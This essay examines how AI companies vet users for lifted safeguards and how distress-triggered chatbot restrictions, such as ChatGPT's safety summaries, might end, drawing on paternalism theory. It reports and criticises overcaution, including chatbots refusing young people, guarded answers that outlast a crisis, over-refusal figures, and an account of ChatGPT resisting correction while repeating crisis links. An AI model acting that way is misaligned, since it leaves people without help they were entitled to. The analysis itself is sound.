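Researchers in the life sciences face similar restrictions, because information that helps develop a vaccine might also help someone do harm. OpenAI has two programmes for them. One of them, *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, covers its general models. Applicants need a verifiable identity and employer, authority to apply on the employer's behalf, and a research purpose that fits the employer's mission. The employer must report suspected misuse within 24 hours, and OpenAI can suspend access at its sole discretion.

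The other programme covers GPT-Rosalind, a family of models for life-science research. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research* reports that, at launch, OpenAI limited access to business customers in the United States that did legitimate research with a clear public benefit, had controls against abuse, and restricted the model to approved users in secure settings. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* now describes two tiers. Discovery is for everyday work such as reviewing literature and planning experiments, while Research is for frontier work and has its own review. Labs at American universities can apply through the scientist who runs the lab.

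Anthropic likewise offers its most capable model for cybersecurity and life sciences only to vetted organisations, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Approval in one field doesn't carry over to the other, so a user approved for malware analysis is still subject to the ordinary biology safeguards.

### What the companies are checking

When individuals apply, the companies seem to check skill least. Someone applying alone for Anthropic's Defense Access supplies a photo ID, possibly a live selfie, and a description of her security work. She doesn't have to take an exam or have a certificate. The identity check can't reveal her intentions, but it makes it easier to hold her responsible and harder for her to return under another name after a ban.

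The security key provides even less information about her. It is meant to stop someone else from taking over her account, a sensible precaution because an account with reduced refusals is worth stealing.

An employer serves as a proxy for honesty and supervision. A hospital or university can discipline its staff and has a reputation to lose, so OpenAI can rely on the institution without judging each researcher. The approval therefore often belongs to the institution. Anthropic's approvals don't carry over from one organisation's account to another, so an analyst who changes jobs can't take her employer's access with her, however much she has learned.

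Authorisation probably matters most in security work, and it is the hardest thing to check in advance because it depends on the task. A tester may have written permission to attack a client's network but not a competitor's. OpenAI makes users responsible for staying within their permission. Anthropic asks red teams to confirm that they get approval for every test, and normally requires users in the programme to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse.

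Certificates indicate skill reasonably well but good intentions poorly. A certificate in offensive security shows that its holder knows how to break into systems, but a capable criminal knows that too. A CVE credit seems better because it usually means that someone found a flaw and reported it, which reflects conduct as well as ability. Still, one honest report is thin evidence of what a person will do next year.

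### Requirements without a criterion

Both companies publish what approval requires but not what would guarantee it, which matters most after a refusal. If OpenAI had promised access to anyone who met certain conditions, a professional it refused could point to the condition it had overlooked, and OpenAI would have to show that she hadn't met it or admit a mistake. Without that promise, she can only ask again. The users who lost Blue after the verification fault had the same problem, because the company had made no commitment that required it to restore their access, even though the error was its own.

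Publishing the reasons for refusal would help applicants, even without a guarantee of approval. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) listed several: the applicant's main business was not defence, Anthropic could not confirm the applicant's identity, or a government could force the applicant to hand over access. Anthropic was also more cautious about organisations that mainly served military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. The current version omits this list. An applicant who reads only that version could spend weeks collecting certificates when the obstacle is her country's laws or her employer's clients, neither of which she can change.

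Anthropic's *Claude Mythos access* offers even less guidance, with no indication of what would make an application succeed. Organisations can sign up to apply, or at least express interest, and Anthropic will contact any that "may be eligible".

### Who is left out

Both companies accept independent researchers into their basic security tiers, and Anthropic explicitly includes volunteers who maintain open-source software and people who hunt for bugs in return for rewards. The higher tiers are closed to them. OpenAI says that some individuals may have Red "as an exception", but that individuals can't currently apply for it, so the rest have no exit criterion to meet.

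In biology, independent researchers have no way to get the restriction lifted themselves. A student at an American university might get GPT-Rosalind through its academic plan if the head of her lab applies, but an equally able student in Nairobi can't use that plan, and neither can an amateur without an institution. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* also uses institutional position as a proxy, though for offering subscriptions rather than lifting safeguards. Its team plan for scientists requires a principal investigator or equivalent at an academic or nonprofit institution.

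Access to security tools also depends on location. OpenAI won't approve an account in a region where Daybreak is unavailable, regardless of the owner's record. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government. That may be prudent for tests on power grids, but a utility outside the US might reasonably hesitate to submit its plans.

Other people do security work without formal credentials. For example, someone who looks after the computers at a small charity may handle security because nobody else will. She would be eligible to apply for Defense Access, which is open to employees who regularly do security work. If the charity needed more access than that, she might have no certificate or published research to show, and no budget for either. Anthropic says that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough, and that the name on the evidence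 must match the person or organisation it is verifying. The name requirement could also be awkward for bug hunters who built their reputations under pseudonyms.

Unequal access may reinforce itself. If AI makes it much easier to find flaws, people with access will collect more of the public credits that count as evidence of expertise, and newcomers will look less qualified than they are. This may not happen, because the ordinary models still do a good deal of security work. Subsidies could reduce the financial part of the problem. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* invites critical infrastructure organisations, nonprofits and open-source maintainers to ask for cheaper access, but does not guarantee that they are eligible.

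### Would a public standard help impostors?

The companies have a decent reason not to publish exactly what is enough for approval. If OpenAI did, an attacker could put together just that, and a reviewer bound by the published criteria would have to approve him even if something else in the application looked wrong. OpenAI is clearly worried about impostors. When it introduced Blue and Red, it also announced plans for stronger barriers against unauthorised people joining, SiliconANGLE reported.

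This argument combines a worry about publishing the standard with a worry about being bound by it. Anthropic already publishes its evidence list, so it presumably thinks impostors gain little from reading it, but it remains free to refuse someone who matches the list. A company that needs discretion can therefore still tell applicants a great deal about the standard.

A requirement is safe to publish if knowing it doesn't make it easier to fake. An attacker who learns that he needs a security key, for example, still has to register one. Requirements for third-party evidence are nearly as safe to publish. Anthropic prefers links to public registers and certification directories that it can check, and an impostor who knows this still has to get onto the register or steal the identity of somebody who is on it.

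A company can safely publish the questions it asks applicants about their work, but it shouldn't publish a model answer, which would soon turn up in bad applications. It should also keep secret how it detects forged documents and which patterns of use trigger an investigation, because those checks depend partly on surprise. It can still publish time limits, general grounds for refusal, and the reasons someone would lose access. It could usually tell the analyst that it had been unable to confirm her employer, but not which database it had searched.

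A binding promise is riskier than publication, but a wrong decision does less damage in the basic tiers, where many safeguards remain after approval. OpenAI could promise Blue to anyone with a verified identity, a secure account and a recent CVE credit in their own name, unless it had specific evidence of fraud or misuse. Some bad actors would meet that standard, but some presumably get through discretionary review too, since no reviewer can detect a plan that an applicant hides or hasn't formed yet. In either case, monitoring after approval has to catch them.

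The same promise would be hard to defend for Specialized Access, for which Anthropic's examples include flight operating systems and the infrastructure for transfers between banks. One mistaken approval could hurt a great many people, and the few organisations that need such access can cope with a long review more easily than an analyst working alone can.

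## Do safeguards triggered by signs of distress ever end?

Some safeguards triggered by signs of distress end with the message or conversation that triggered them. The notes that carry a warning from one ChatGPT conversation to the next last longer, but OpenAI hasn't published how long. An adult who has said something alarming therefore can't wait to reach a certain age for the restrictions to end, as a teenager can, or apply to have them lifted, as a security analyst can.

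### What the chatbots do, and for how long

OpenAI and Anthropic have several ways of responding when a user shows signs of suicidal thinking, delusion, disordered eating or dependence on the chatbot.

| Response | How long it lasts | Does the user find out? | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT passes a message to a different model (2025) | One message | Only by asking | The next message gets a new decision |
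| Claude's app shows a helpline banner | Until the user dismisses it; it can return after about two hours | Yes | The user |
| Claude withholds diet and exercise figures | The rest of the conversation | Anthropic's instructions don't require it | The end of the conversation |
| ChatGPT draws on a note about an earlier conversation | "A limited time" | OpenAI doesn't say | OpenAI gives no date or condition |
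| OpenAI alerts a trusted contact | One alert, under a standing arrangement | Yes, before anyone reviews the conversation | Either person can end the arrangement |

OpenAI was testing switching models in September 2025. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a post quoted by Willison (2025) that the system decided message by message and that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, users couldn't turn the switching off, and some who had paid for a particular model were angry about it. Because the system decides again with each message, the switching hardly needs a separate rule for ending it, although someone who talks about a bereavement every evening might get the other model every evening. OpenAI's May 2026 announcements about distress don't mention the switching, so it's unclear whether it continues.

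Claude's helpline banner doesn't restrict anything. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* tells users that they can dismiss it and that ignoring the helplines won't affect their account. Easy dismissal matters because, according to Anthropic's protocol on suicide and self-harm, the detector also reacts to novels about suicide and to people asking how to help a friend. The protocol doesn't mention how long any extra caution lasts. Google has announced a similar hotline referral for its Gemini chatbot, according to KQED's *Google Updates Suicide, Self-Harm Safeguards in Gemini as AI Lawsuits Mount*.

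Changes to the answers themselves are harder to notice. Anthropic publishes the system prompt, the standing instructions Claude receives before a conversation starts, in *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). Under the version dated September 1, if a user shows signs of disordered eating, Claude should give no precise diet or exercise guidance "anywhere else in the conversation", even if the numbers would support a healthier goal. Anthropic includes no condition for relaxing this rule. Suppose a woman mentions that she sometimes makes herself sick after meals, and later in the same chat asks how much carbohydrate to eat because she has diabetes. Read literally, the rule still applies. She could start a new conversation, but Anthropic doesn't instruct Claude to tell her that this might help.

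Under the same instructions, Claude should avoid reinforcing delusions and should share its concern openly, so the user at least learns that something has changed. To address dependence, OpenAI trains ChatGPT to encourage contact with other people, and it also describes suggesting breaks after long use. Neither company says how long a sign of delusion or dependence should affect later answers.

Within a conversation, a user may not be able to end the safeguards by saying that the crisis is over. Common Sense Media (2026) tested Claude with accounts representing users aged 13 to 17 and found that it kept to its crisis response when testers pushed back or tried to change the subject. That seems right in an emergency, since a suicidal person may well deny being suicidal, but it also means that someone Claude has misread can say little to correct the mistake.

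### The notes that outlast a conversation

OpenAI calls its notes "safety summaries". It tested the updates that included them on GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, using deliberately difficult cases. The updates improved safe responses across conversations by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI reports no comparison between keeping a note for a week and keeping it for three months, so the results support remembering a crisis for some time but don't show how long.

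A user can't end a note's effect by turning off memory or personalisation. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* explains that these settings don't disable safety features that use earlier context. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* adds that these features can also operate in temporary chats, which don't appear in the user's history. Neither the May announcement nor the page on data controls explains how a user could find out that a note exists, correct it or have it removed, or whether deleting the original conversation deletes the note. By contrast, even an adult under court-ordered guardianship can normally read the order and challenge it.

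Errors in the notes are probably uncommon but not negligible. Across more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy. If the distressed adult describes a film and a note wrongly records that he threatened his brother, he has no obvious way to correct it.

Some secrecy is reasonable here, as it is when the companies vet security professionals. Under Anthropic's child safety instructions, for example, Claude withholds the cues that led to a refusal so that people can't simply rephrase the request. But OpenAI could publish how long a note lasts without revealing what triggers one. Someone might then wait for the note to expire. That is less worrying in a suicidal crisis, where much of the purpose is to get the person through the next few weeks, than when the note concerns a planned attack on someone else.

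### Why distress is harder than age

An age restriction can end for good when a user turns 18, but a suicidal crisis can pass in an afternoon and return next month. The company knows about the crisis only from what the person types. Anthropic, announcing a $5 million grant programme for research on users' wellbeing, points out that a user in distress might not share thoughts of self-harm right away. The end of a crisis is at least as difficult to see. Someone who stops mentioning suicide may have recovered, but may also have moved to another chatbot or learned which words bring up the helpline. A rule that lifted the safeguard after a month without warning signs would treat these cases alike and give people a reason to hide how they feel.

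Detection also produces many false alarms because the conversations it looks for are rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of the users active in a given week, or 1,500 in every million, had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. Suppose a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else (these rates are invented, since OpenAI doesn't publish them). For every million users, it would correctly flag 1,350 people and wrongly flag 9,985, so only about 12% of the people it flagged would have had such conversations.

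OpenAI accepts this trade-off and compares it to screening for a rare disease. A false alarm that changes one answer does little damage. But if each flag lasts four weeks and the detector wrongly flags different people each week, about 40,000 of the million users would be wrongly restricted at any one time. Safeguards that last longer therefore need more accurate triggers. Human review could remove some of these errors, but OpenAI describes a model writing the notes and doesn't mention a person checking each one.

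Noshin and Sultana (2026), in *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT*, found a possible false alarm in Reddit discussions from the second half of 2025. One user said that ChatGPT kept giving wrong information, resisted correction, and repeatedly sent links to a mental health crisis line during the argument. This is one person's account, which the researchers paraphrased to protect the writer, but it illustrates why appealing through the chat itself could be awkward. A detector may classify a user's frustration at being misjudged as further distress.

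Experts don't always agree on these cases either. When OpenAI had clinicians rate whether ChatGPT's responses were desirable, the clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. They had the conversation in front of them, and deciding from a distance whether somebody has recovered would presumably be harder.

The companies have also tested for excessive caution, but mostly not for caution that outlasts a crisis. Anthropic reported in December 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5 refused only 0.075% of harmless requests related to suicide and self-harm, such as questions about prevention research. Those requests had no earlier conversation, so the test couldn't show whether Claude refuses harmless requests because of a user's previous messages. OpenAI found no meaningful preference between ordinary answers written with and without safety summaries. This is somewhat reassuring about everyday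 chats, but OpenAI doesn't report results for people who had recovered from a crisis.

### When caution leaves someone without help

How long guarded answers last matters mainly if they have drawbacks for the user, and *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"* (Cha, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to think they do, at least for young people. In July and August 2025, the researchers interviewed 19 practitioners in the United States who work with vulnerable children and teenagers. Many were social workers, therapists or psychologists. The researchers based 12 scenarios on documented harms to children, including abuse, eating disorders and isolation. For each scenario, they used an AI model to help write a message from a young person, then collected two real chatbot answers. Each practitioner judged two or three scenarios.

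Many child-safety tests count a refusal as a safe answer, but the practitioners often saw it as harmful. One called it a missed opportunity, and another thought it irresponsible to leave a child with no follow-up and no way to get through the next moments. A third worried about children who have heard all their lives that they can't rely on anyone. If such a child finally asks for support and is refused, she may conclude there is no point in asking again.

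Most of the practitioners wanted chatbots to ask about a young person's situation before giving advice, and then to help the young person reach a human being. They disagreed about the details. When one chatbot suggested that a child talk to their mother, one practitioner agreed and another thought the advice could be very dangerous in that child's circumstances. The practitioners also weren't asking chatbots to answer every question. In one scenario, a young person who had failed a test asked where to find high bridges, and one practitioner was alarmed that a chatbot might give the address.

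The study is small, and its invented exchanges were one message long, so it can't show what happens when a chatbot stays cautious for weeks. It also concerns children, while OpenAI's notes can affect adults. But the objection to refusal seems likely to grow with time. One unhelpful answer during a crisis is a missed opportunity, but a month of them might lead a person to stop confiding in the chatbot. That could be healthy if he turns to his sister instead, but dangerous if he turns to nobody.

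OpenAI trains ChatGPT to decline the unsafe part of a request and help with the rest where it safely can, which is gentler than blanket refusal. A note about a user would fit the practitioners' advice fairly well if it led ChatGPT to ask how the person is doing, but not if it led ChatGPT to withhold harmless information without explanation.

### What gambling self-exclusion offers as a comparison

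Gambling has a much more explicit procedure for ending restrictions on people who may be at risk. Someone who uses Gamstop, the British block on online gambling, can know from the start how long the term is and that they will need to make a phone call and wait a day before gambling again afterwards.

Unlike Gamstop, OpenAI infers the need for a ChatGPT note instead of waiting for the user to ask, and the user doesn't know how long the note will last. But the note should expire without the user doing anything, while a Gamstop customer who does nothing stays blocked for years. Automatic expiry is easier on people who are too unwell or disorganised to apply for release.

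The better default depends on what the restriction takes away. A recovered gambler who never phones Gamstop to lift the block loses a pastime, and one who hasn't recovered is probably better off blocked, so it is reasonable for Gamstop to leave the block in place. A chatbot's caution may affect questions about medication, travel or food, as well as conversations that help the user feel better, so continuing it by default does more harm.

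Gamstop's rules are very clear, but they aren't evidence that the phone call or the extra day prevents relapse. To test that, researchers would need to compare customers who had to ask for release with similar customers whose blocks simply expired. People who exclude themselves have already decided to change, and some of them would have cut down anyway, so showing that they gamble less afterward wouldn't be enough. Results from volunteers would also be a poor guide to how people respond to restrictions they never requested. Both kinds of restriction can push people elsewhere. A gambler may find a site outside the scheme, and a ChatGPT user can open a different chatbot that has no record of his crisis.

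### Should someone in crisis be able to lift a safeguard at once?

Gamstop refuses to end a gambling block early because the person asking may be in the state the block was meant to guard against. It has some authority to refuse, since the customer asked it to when he signed up. OpenAI has no such request to rely on when it keeps a note about a user's distress. It has to argue that the user can't judge the danger well at the moment, and that argument weakens as the crisis eases.

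Trusted Contact is the measure closest to self-exclusion, because an adult chooses it in advance. OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* explains that each account can have one contact, who must accept within a week. If automated monitoring picks up a serious concern about suicide, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact. Trained reviewers then look at the conversation, aiming to finish in under an hour, and decide whether to alert the contact. The alert is short and includes none of the chat. The contact gains no power over the account.

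OpenAI mentions no waiting period for removing the contact. A user could therefore set up the feature while well and remove the contact just when an alert would matter most. A one-day delay, like the one in gambling, would make that harder.

The delay could also put people in danger. Cha and colleagues point out that a guardian who monitors a young person may be the one causing the harm, and the same could be true of an adult's partner. If the delay were compulsory, a woman might try to remove her violent boyfriend as her contact, and hours later OpenAI could still tell him that she had been discussing suicide. It would be safer to keep immediate removal as the default and let users choose a delay when they add the contact. Some users might choose a delay under pressure from the contact, so OpenAI would still need a way to cancel it quickly for anyone who reports abuse.

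Whether a safeguard that the user didn't choose should end depends on what he wants to unlock. He should be able to dismiss a helpline banner immediately, as Claude's users can. Nobody should be able to get instructions for suicide by typing that he feels better, and ChatGPT is trained to refuse them to everyone anyway. The difficult requests are those that are suspicious only because of the earlier crisis, such as a question about the usual dose of a sleeping pill from someone who was suicidal last week. ChatGPT could mention the earlier conversation and ask what has changed. The user's answer wouldn't prove much, but he would at least know why the reply was guarded.

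OpenAI could also let him ask for the note's removal and remove it a day later. The delay would help if the danger was an impulse that passed within the day, but it would do little to stop someone with a settled plan, who could make the request and wait.

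## Does a person who is restricted for their own good have a claim to a way out?

An adult whose crisis has passed may have no legal right to franker answers from ChatGPT. He could still have a moral claim against OpenAI, meaning that the company would wrong him if it treated him as a danger to himself for longer than it had reason to. The main argument for such a claim builds on soft paternalism:

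1. A soft-paternalist restriction is justified only while the person lacks some competence that the choice requires.
2. People's competence changes.
3. If the restrictor never checks, it will keep some restrictions after their justification has gone.
4. It is wrong to go on restricting someone for her own good without a justification.
5. The restrictor must therefore check whether she still lacks the competence, and lift the restriction if she doesn't.

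The restrictor is whoever imposes the limit, such as a company or a legislature. Competence is whatever the person needs for the choice to be properly her own, such as skill, information or a clear head.

### Does the justification depend on competence?

Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), held that society may compel a person only to prevent harm to others, and that his own good "is not a sufficient warrant". He made an exception for people who haven't reached maturity, who need protection against their own actions as well as against other people. But Mill thought that once people can improve through conviction or persuasion, nobody may compel them for their own good.

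Mill extended this exception to whole societies. He thought despotism was a legitimate way to govern "barbarians" if it aimed to improve them and succeeded. He spent most of his working life at the East India Company, which ruled much of India, and in this passage he named no one but the rulers to decide when their subjects were ready. Mill therefore supports the idea that incompetence justifies a restriction only while it lasts, but his own use of the idea is a warning that a condition for release is worth little if the only people who judge whether it has been met are those who benefit from the restriction.

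Mill also allowed for adults who temporarily can't think clearly. In a later chapter of *On Liberty*, he says that when a danger is possible but not certain, a bystander should only warn the person about to run the risk, unless that person is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to reflect properly. Someone in a suicidal crisis would often fit the last description.

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg took the more clear-cut view that harm to oneself is never a good reason for a criminal prohibition when the choice is voluntary enough, as Arneson explains in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* (2005). A guarded answer from a chatbot is much milder than a prosecution, so OpenAI could reply that such an answer hardly needs a justification. That seems right for a helpline banner that the user can dismiss, but not for a month of evasive answers about his medication.

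Another way to test a restriction is to ask whether the person would accept it later. Gerald Dworkin, in *Paternalism* (1972), describes a parent's restrictions as a wager that the child will come to see they were wise. A woman of 25 may well be glad that ChatGPT refused to engage in sexual roleplay with her at 14. It is harder to imagine her being glad that the restriction lasted for years after she could handle the adult version. Chwang points out that Dworkin's remarks on later consent were brief and covered only parents and children. Later consent can also be a poor test because a restriction can shape the person who judges it. Someone who has grown up with a cautious chatbot may approve of the caution because she has never known anything else.

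For adults, Dworkin asks what protections fully rational people would agree to in advance, knowing that they are sometimes ignorant, weak-willed or upset. He thinks they would accept something like insurance against dangerous decisions they couldn't reverse. For suicide, he suggests they would reject an absolute prohibition but might accept an enforced waiting period, since everyone knows that fear and depression can pass. This reasoning supports both being cautious after a crisis and later ending that caution.

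A person may object while the restriction is still in force. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism*, an extract from the philosopher C. L. Ten, discusses Mill's example of a man whom a bystander pulls back from an unsafe bridge. Ten argues that if the man then condemns the interference, any further interference is wrong, though the original interference was not, provided nobody knew that he would object. This works well for the man on the bridge, who simply didn't know about the danger. But a suicidal man's objection may be part of the crisis, so it seems better for an objection to trigger a check than to lift the restriction automatically.

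In *Against Autonomy* (2013), Sarah Conly argues that competent adults make predictable mistakes about how to reach their own goals, and that learning about these mistakes doesn't reliably prevent them. She would let the state forbid some choices outright, including smoking. If she is right, a restriction can remain justified after a person becomes as competent as anyone else, and the argument above fails at its first step.

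But Conly's view gives little support to restrictions that single people out, because her reasons rest on biases that nearly everyone has. If OpenAI relied on those reasons to keep a recovered man on guarded answers, it would have to explain why his equally biased neighbour gets franker ones. Conly also requires that a ban serve people's own long-term aims, that it work, that its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, and that there be no more efficient way to do the job. Any of these can stop being true, so somebody still has to review the policy, even if nobody reviews individual cases.

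### Does competence change?

A 17-year-old is usually more competent than she was at 13, and the 1989 Convention on the Rights of the Child refers to this as the "evolving capacities of the child". Varadan, in *The principle of evolving capacities under the UN Convention*, counts only two uses of the phrase in the treaty, in articles 5 and 14(2). Both concern guidance from parents, although campaigners often quote the phrase as though it settled how restrictions should end. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, which monitors the treaty, has used the term more than 80 times in its published interpretations, called general comments. Its *General comment No. 20* (2016) is about adolescence.

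UNICEF's *Growing with Rights* (2026) divides the idea into developmental, protective and emancipatory dimensions. Roughly, children's abilities grow, children need protection while this happens, and adults should make room for the abilities children already have. UNICEF also lists questions for policymakers and parents in particular situations, which suits an idea that is hard to turn into a single rule.

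The Convention supports adjusting restrictions as children grow, but it doesn't explicitly entitle each child to an individual assessment. It defines a child as anyone under 18, unless the law sets an earlier age of majority. Article 12 comes closer because it requires states to give a child's views weight according to her age and maturity, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Children's Rights* explains. But a right to have one's views considered is much weaker than a right to leave. The Convention also binds governments rather than companies, and the United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, hasn't ratified it.

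Restricting people may make them less competent. Feinberg (1971), in *Legal Paternalism*, warned that adults treated as children will become like children, because they lose the power of judgement when others choose for them. He thought even children must at some point stop being "treated as children" or they will never become responsible adults. Some advocates of children's liberation go further and claim that young people are incapable only because adults deny them rights. On that view, a restriction can continue indefinitely because it causes the incapacity used to justify it.

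Suppose a teenager can learn to discount flattery only by practicing with a chatbot that sometimes flatters her. If the teen version never flatters anyone, she will fail a check on her 18th birthday, and a restrictor that waited until she had learned would never lift the restriction. It would therefore owe her some supervised practice as well as a check. Feinberg offers no data on how much practice helps.

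### Does a child have a right to an open future?

Feinberg later argued that children have their own claim against adults who limit their prospects. Millum, in *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future* (2014), explains the idea before arguing against it. A young child can't yet exercise some adult rights, such as the right to choose a religion. Feinberg said that adults hold these rights in trust for her and can violate them in advance. A two-month-old can't walk down the pavement, but someone who cut off the baby's legs would already have violated the right to do so. Feinberg called these rights together the child's right to an open future.

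Millum thinks this derivation fails. He argues that respecting autonomy means respecting what an autonomous person decides now. If Amitabh lends Bailu his pen today, it doesn't matter that he refused yesterday or would refuse tomorrow. A small child isn't yet autonomous, so there is no present decision to respect, and her future autonomy can't simply take its place. Millum also says the example of the legs is misleading. Cutting them off would violate the baby's existing right to bodily integrity, and it would destroy a capacity rather than remove a few options.

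Millum distinguishes several versions of a child's right to an open future. The most demanding would keep open every option that the future adult might permissibly choose, which is implausible. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a child is hardly harmed by not learning every instrument in the orchestra. The least demanding protects only the development of her capacities, and Millum thinks this is too uncontroversial to settle most disputes about how to raise children.

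The modest version rules out a restriction that keeps a teenager incapable, but it doesn't show that she must be able to leave early. A restriction on romantic roleplay that ends at 18 closes off almost nothing permanently, since she can try it then. Years without a useful study tool could do more lasting damage if they affected which university she got into. The right to an open future therefore matters more for what a restriction covers than for exactly when it ends.

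### What happens if nobody checks?

Suppose a company restricts 1,000 people because of a crisis, and each month 5% of those still in crisis recover (an invented rate). After a year, about 46% (1 − 0.95¹²) will have recovered. A company that never checked would then be restricting about 460 people without a justification. If it checked every three months and always judged correctly, at most about 14% of the people under restriction at any time would have recovered.

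Real checks make mistakes, and the risk adds up. If each quarterly check wrongly clears one in ten people still in crisis, and the errors are independent, someone who stays in crisis all year has about a 34% chance of losing the protection. More frequent checks release recovered people sooner but also give the company more chances to release someone by mistake.

Checking whether someone still needs a restriction can also be more intrusive than the restriction itself. To find out whether a man has recovered, OpenAI would have to ask him about his state of mind or look for signs of it in his conversations. He might reasonably prefer two more weeks of guarded answers to that.

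The argument leaves out one way to avoid this, which is to have the restriction expire on a set date without anyone checking the individual. The date is a guess about how long the incompetence will last, so it will be too late for some people and too early for others, but it prevents the restriction from continuing indefinitely. The conclusion should therefore be that a restrictor must either check the individual or set an end date based on decent evidence about when people usually gain or regain the competence.

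Which of these is better depends partly on who has to prove what. Dworkin puts a heavy burden on the authorities to show the harm they want to prevent and how likely it is. Nobody should have to prove that conduct affecting only herself is safe. For an adult, this favours expiry. A note about a crisis would lapse unless OpenAI had a fresh reason to renew it. The presumption is reversed for children, so a restrictor can more easily justify keeping a restriction until they reach a certain age.

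### Why publish the criteria?

The five steps of the argument don't require whoever imposes a restriction to tell anyone what would lift it. Suppose a careful reviewer at OpenAI looked at every safety note each Monday and deleted those no longer needed. The company could keep the reviewer's standards secret and still satisfy all five steps. The case for a published exit criterion therefore has to rest on other reasons.

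One benefit of telling people how a restriction ends is that they can plan around it. A 17-year-old who knows that her restrictions end in March can put off a project until then, or ask a parent to help in the meantime. If the recovered man knew that a note lasted 30 days, he could take his questions about sleeping pills to a pharmacist until it expired. He wouldn't have to guess whether ChatGPT was being cautious because of the subject or because of him. The benefit grows with the length of the restriction, from small for one day to considerable for five years.

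Publishing the standard also lets people contest a decision. Mill thought human judgement deserves trust only while the means of correcting it are close at hand. He was defending free discussion, but the point also applies to complaints procedures. A reviewer who never hears from the people under review has little chance of discovering his mistakes, and they can't tell him that he has misapplied a standard they have never seen. They also need to know that the restriction exists, and a man with a safety note may not know about it.

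A published standard also helps expose arbitrary treatment, which one person can rarely detect alone. If ChatGPT goes back to normal for one user after a week and for another after three months, there may be a good reason, or the second user may have annoyed the reviewer. With a published standard, a journalist or regulator can collect cases and check whether the outcomes fit it. Without one, a company worried about lawsuits could gradually take longer to lift restrictions and never announce a change of policy.

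These reasons are weaker than the reason for review, because a published standard can also encourage people to hide how they feel. Whoever imposes the restriction can reduce that problem by publishing only its maximum duration and a way to object. The user can then plan and object, though he can't check every detail of the decision. That seems a fair compromise for a restriction meant to protect him from himself.

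### Is it demeaning to test people?

Some egalitarians would object to the checking itself. The political philosopher Ian Carter argued in 2011 that treating people as equals means declining to measure how capable they are once they have passed a basic minimum. A company that rated its adult users' judgement and gave more freedom to those with the highest ratings would violate this principle, even if the ratings were accurate. Many disability-rights advocates go further and reject any threshold of mental capacity for keeping legal rights.

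The objection is strongest for the distressed adult. He could find it humiliating to have to convince a company that he is sane again, perhaps by telling it about his treatment. But a secret note already records a judgement about him that he can't answer, and dropping the check while keeping the note would hardly make him more equal. Expiry avoids both problems, which is another reason to prefer it for adults.

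A test needn't be demeaning if it concerns a task and most people take it. Few people feel insulted by a driving test. A short exercise in which a teenager had to spot a chatbot's invented source would be more like a driving test than a psychiatric interview. It would help if the exercise were optional, so that the restrictions would still end at 18 for a teenager who failed or refused it.

### Is a birthday fairer than an examination?

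The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses whether societies should give people rights by age or by testing them, and lists four problems with tests that it calls "large and insuperable". Testing everyone would be an enormous job, people would have to agree on a procedure, the test might be biased against some groups, and those who ran it might corrupt or misuse it.

That verdict concerns rights such as voting, and some of it is less convincing for chatbots. A company that already talks to millions of teenagers could test them all fairly cheaply. But there is no agreed way to measure whether a person is ready for an unrestricted chatbot. A written test would favour fluent writers and teenagers whose parents coached them. If chatbot companies mark the tests themselves, corruption is perhaps the worst problem.

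An age limit is fair in a different way from a test. Nearly everyone passes through each age, so the limit burdens people equally over their lives, while some people might never pass a test. If the limit is 18, someone aged 17 years and 11 months is restricted despite being hardly different from someone two months older, but a month's wait does her little harm. A 15-year-old with an adult's judgement has a stronger complaint.

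The entry also gives the opposing argument that the state should bear the burden of testing people individually, because an age limit can wrongly deny important rights to those who are competent. Voting matters more than romantic roleplay with a chatbot, so the case for individual testing is weaker here. It would become stronger if schools and employers came to expect everyone to use the full version.

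Some philosophers would keep the restriction even for a teenager who had proved her competence. According to the same entry, Franklin-Hall (2013) argues that adolescents may be autonomous and still be at a stage of life that merits paternalism. If so, age is more than a proxy for competence, and the first step of the argument is false for teenagers. But anyone who takes this view has to explain why being 16 matters, if not because of judgement, experience or self-control. Schrag (1977), in *The Child in the Moral Order*, complained that even fierce opponents of paternalism rely very heavily on the distinction between adults and children without examining its basis.

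Ending restrictions at a set age can probably satisfy a teenager's claim to a way out if there is evidence for the age chosen. Lifting them in stages would satisfy it better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that people should acquire different rights at different ages, because some decisions require more understanding than others. It adds that, for consistency, nobody should have to wait for a right that requires no more competence than one they already have. The single exit from ChatGPT for Teens is difficult to defend on this basis.

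### Why not redesign the product?

The consistency requirement came up in Britain in June 2026, when the government announced plans to ban under-16s from social media and under-18s from romantic companion chatbots. In *The UK plans to ban romantic AI chatbots for under-18s* (2026), Reinecke, Lyreskog and colleagues found the chatbot age limit puzzling because a 17-year-old in Britain can legally have sex but under the plan couldn't roleplay a romance with a chatbot. They suspect the government is treating the roleplay as a kind of pornography, and they ask it to explain the cutoff and publish the evidence.

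They would rather change how AI systems work. In spring 2026 they examined the risks with members of a young people's advisory group, aged 16 to 24. The group thought AI romance could be harmful but was unlikely to affect them or their friends. They were more worried about relying on AI for emotional support, believing answers that sound expert, and losing skills through constant use. Many said they turned to AI because it felt less risky than talking to a teacher, parent or clinician. An advisory group isn't a representative sample, and people may underestimate their own chances of becoming attached to a chatbot. But the risks that worried the group more would remain if Britain banned only romantic chatbots.

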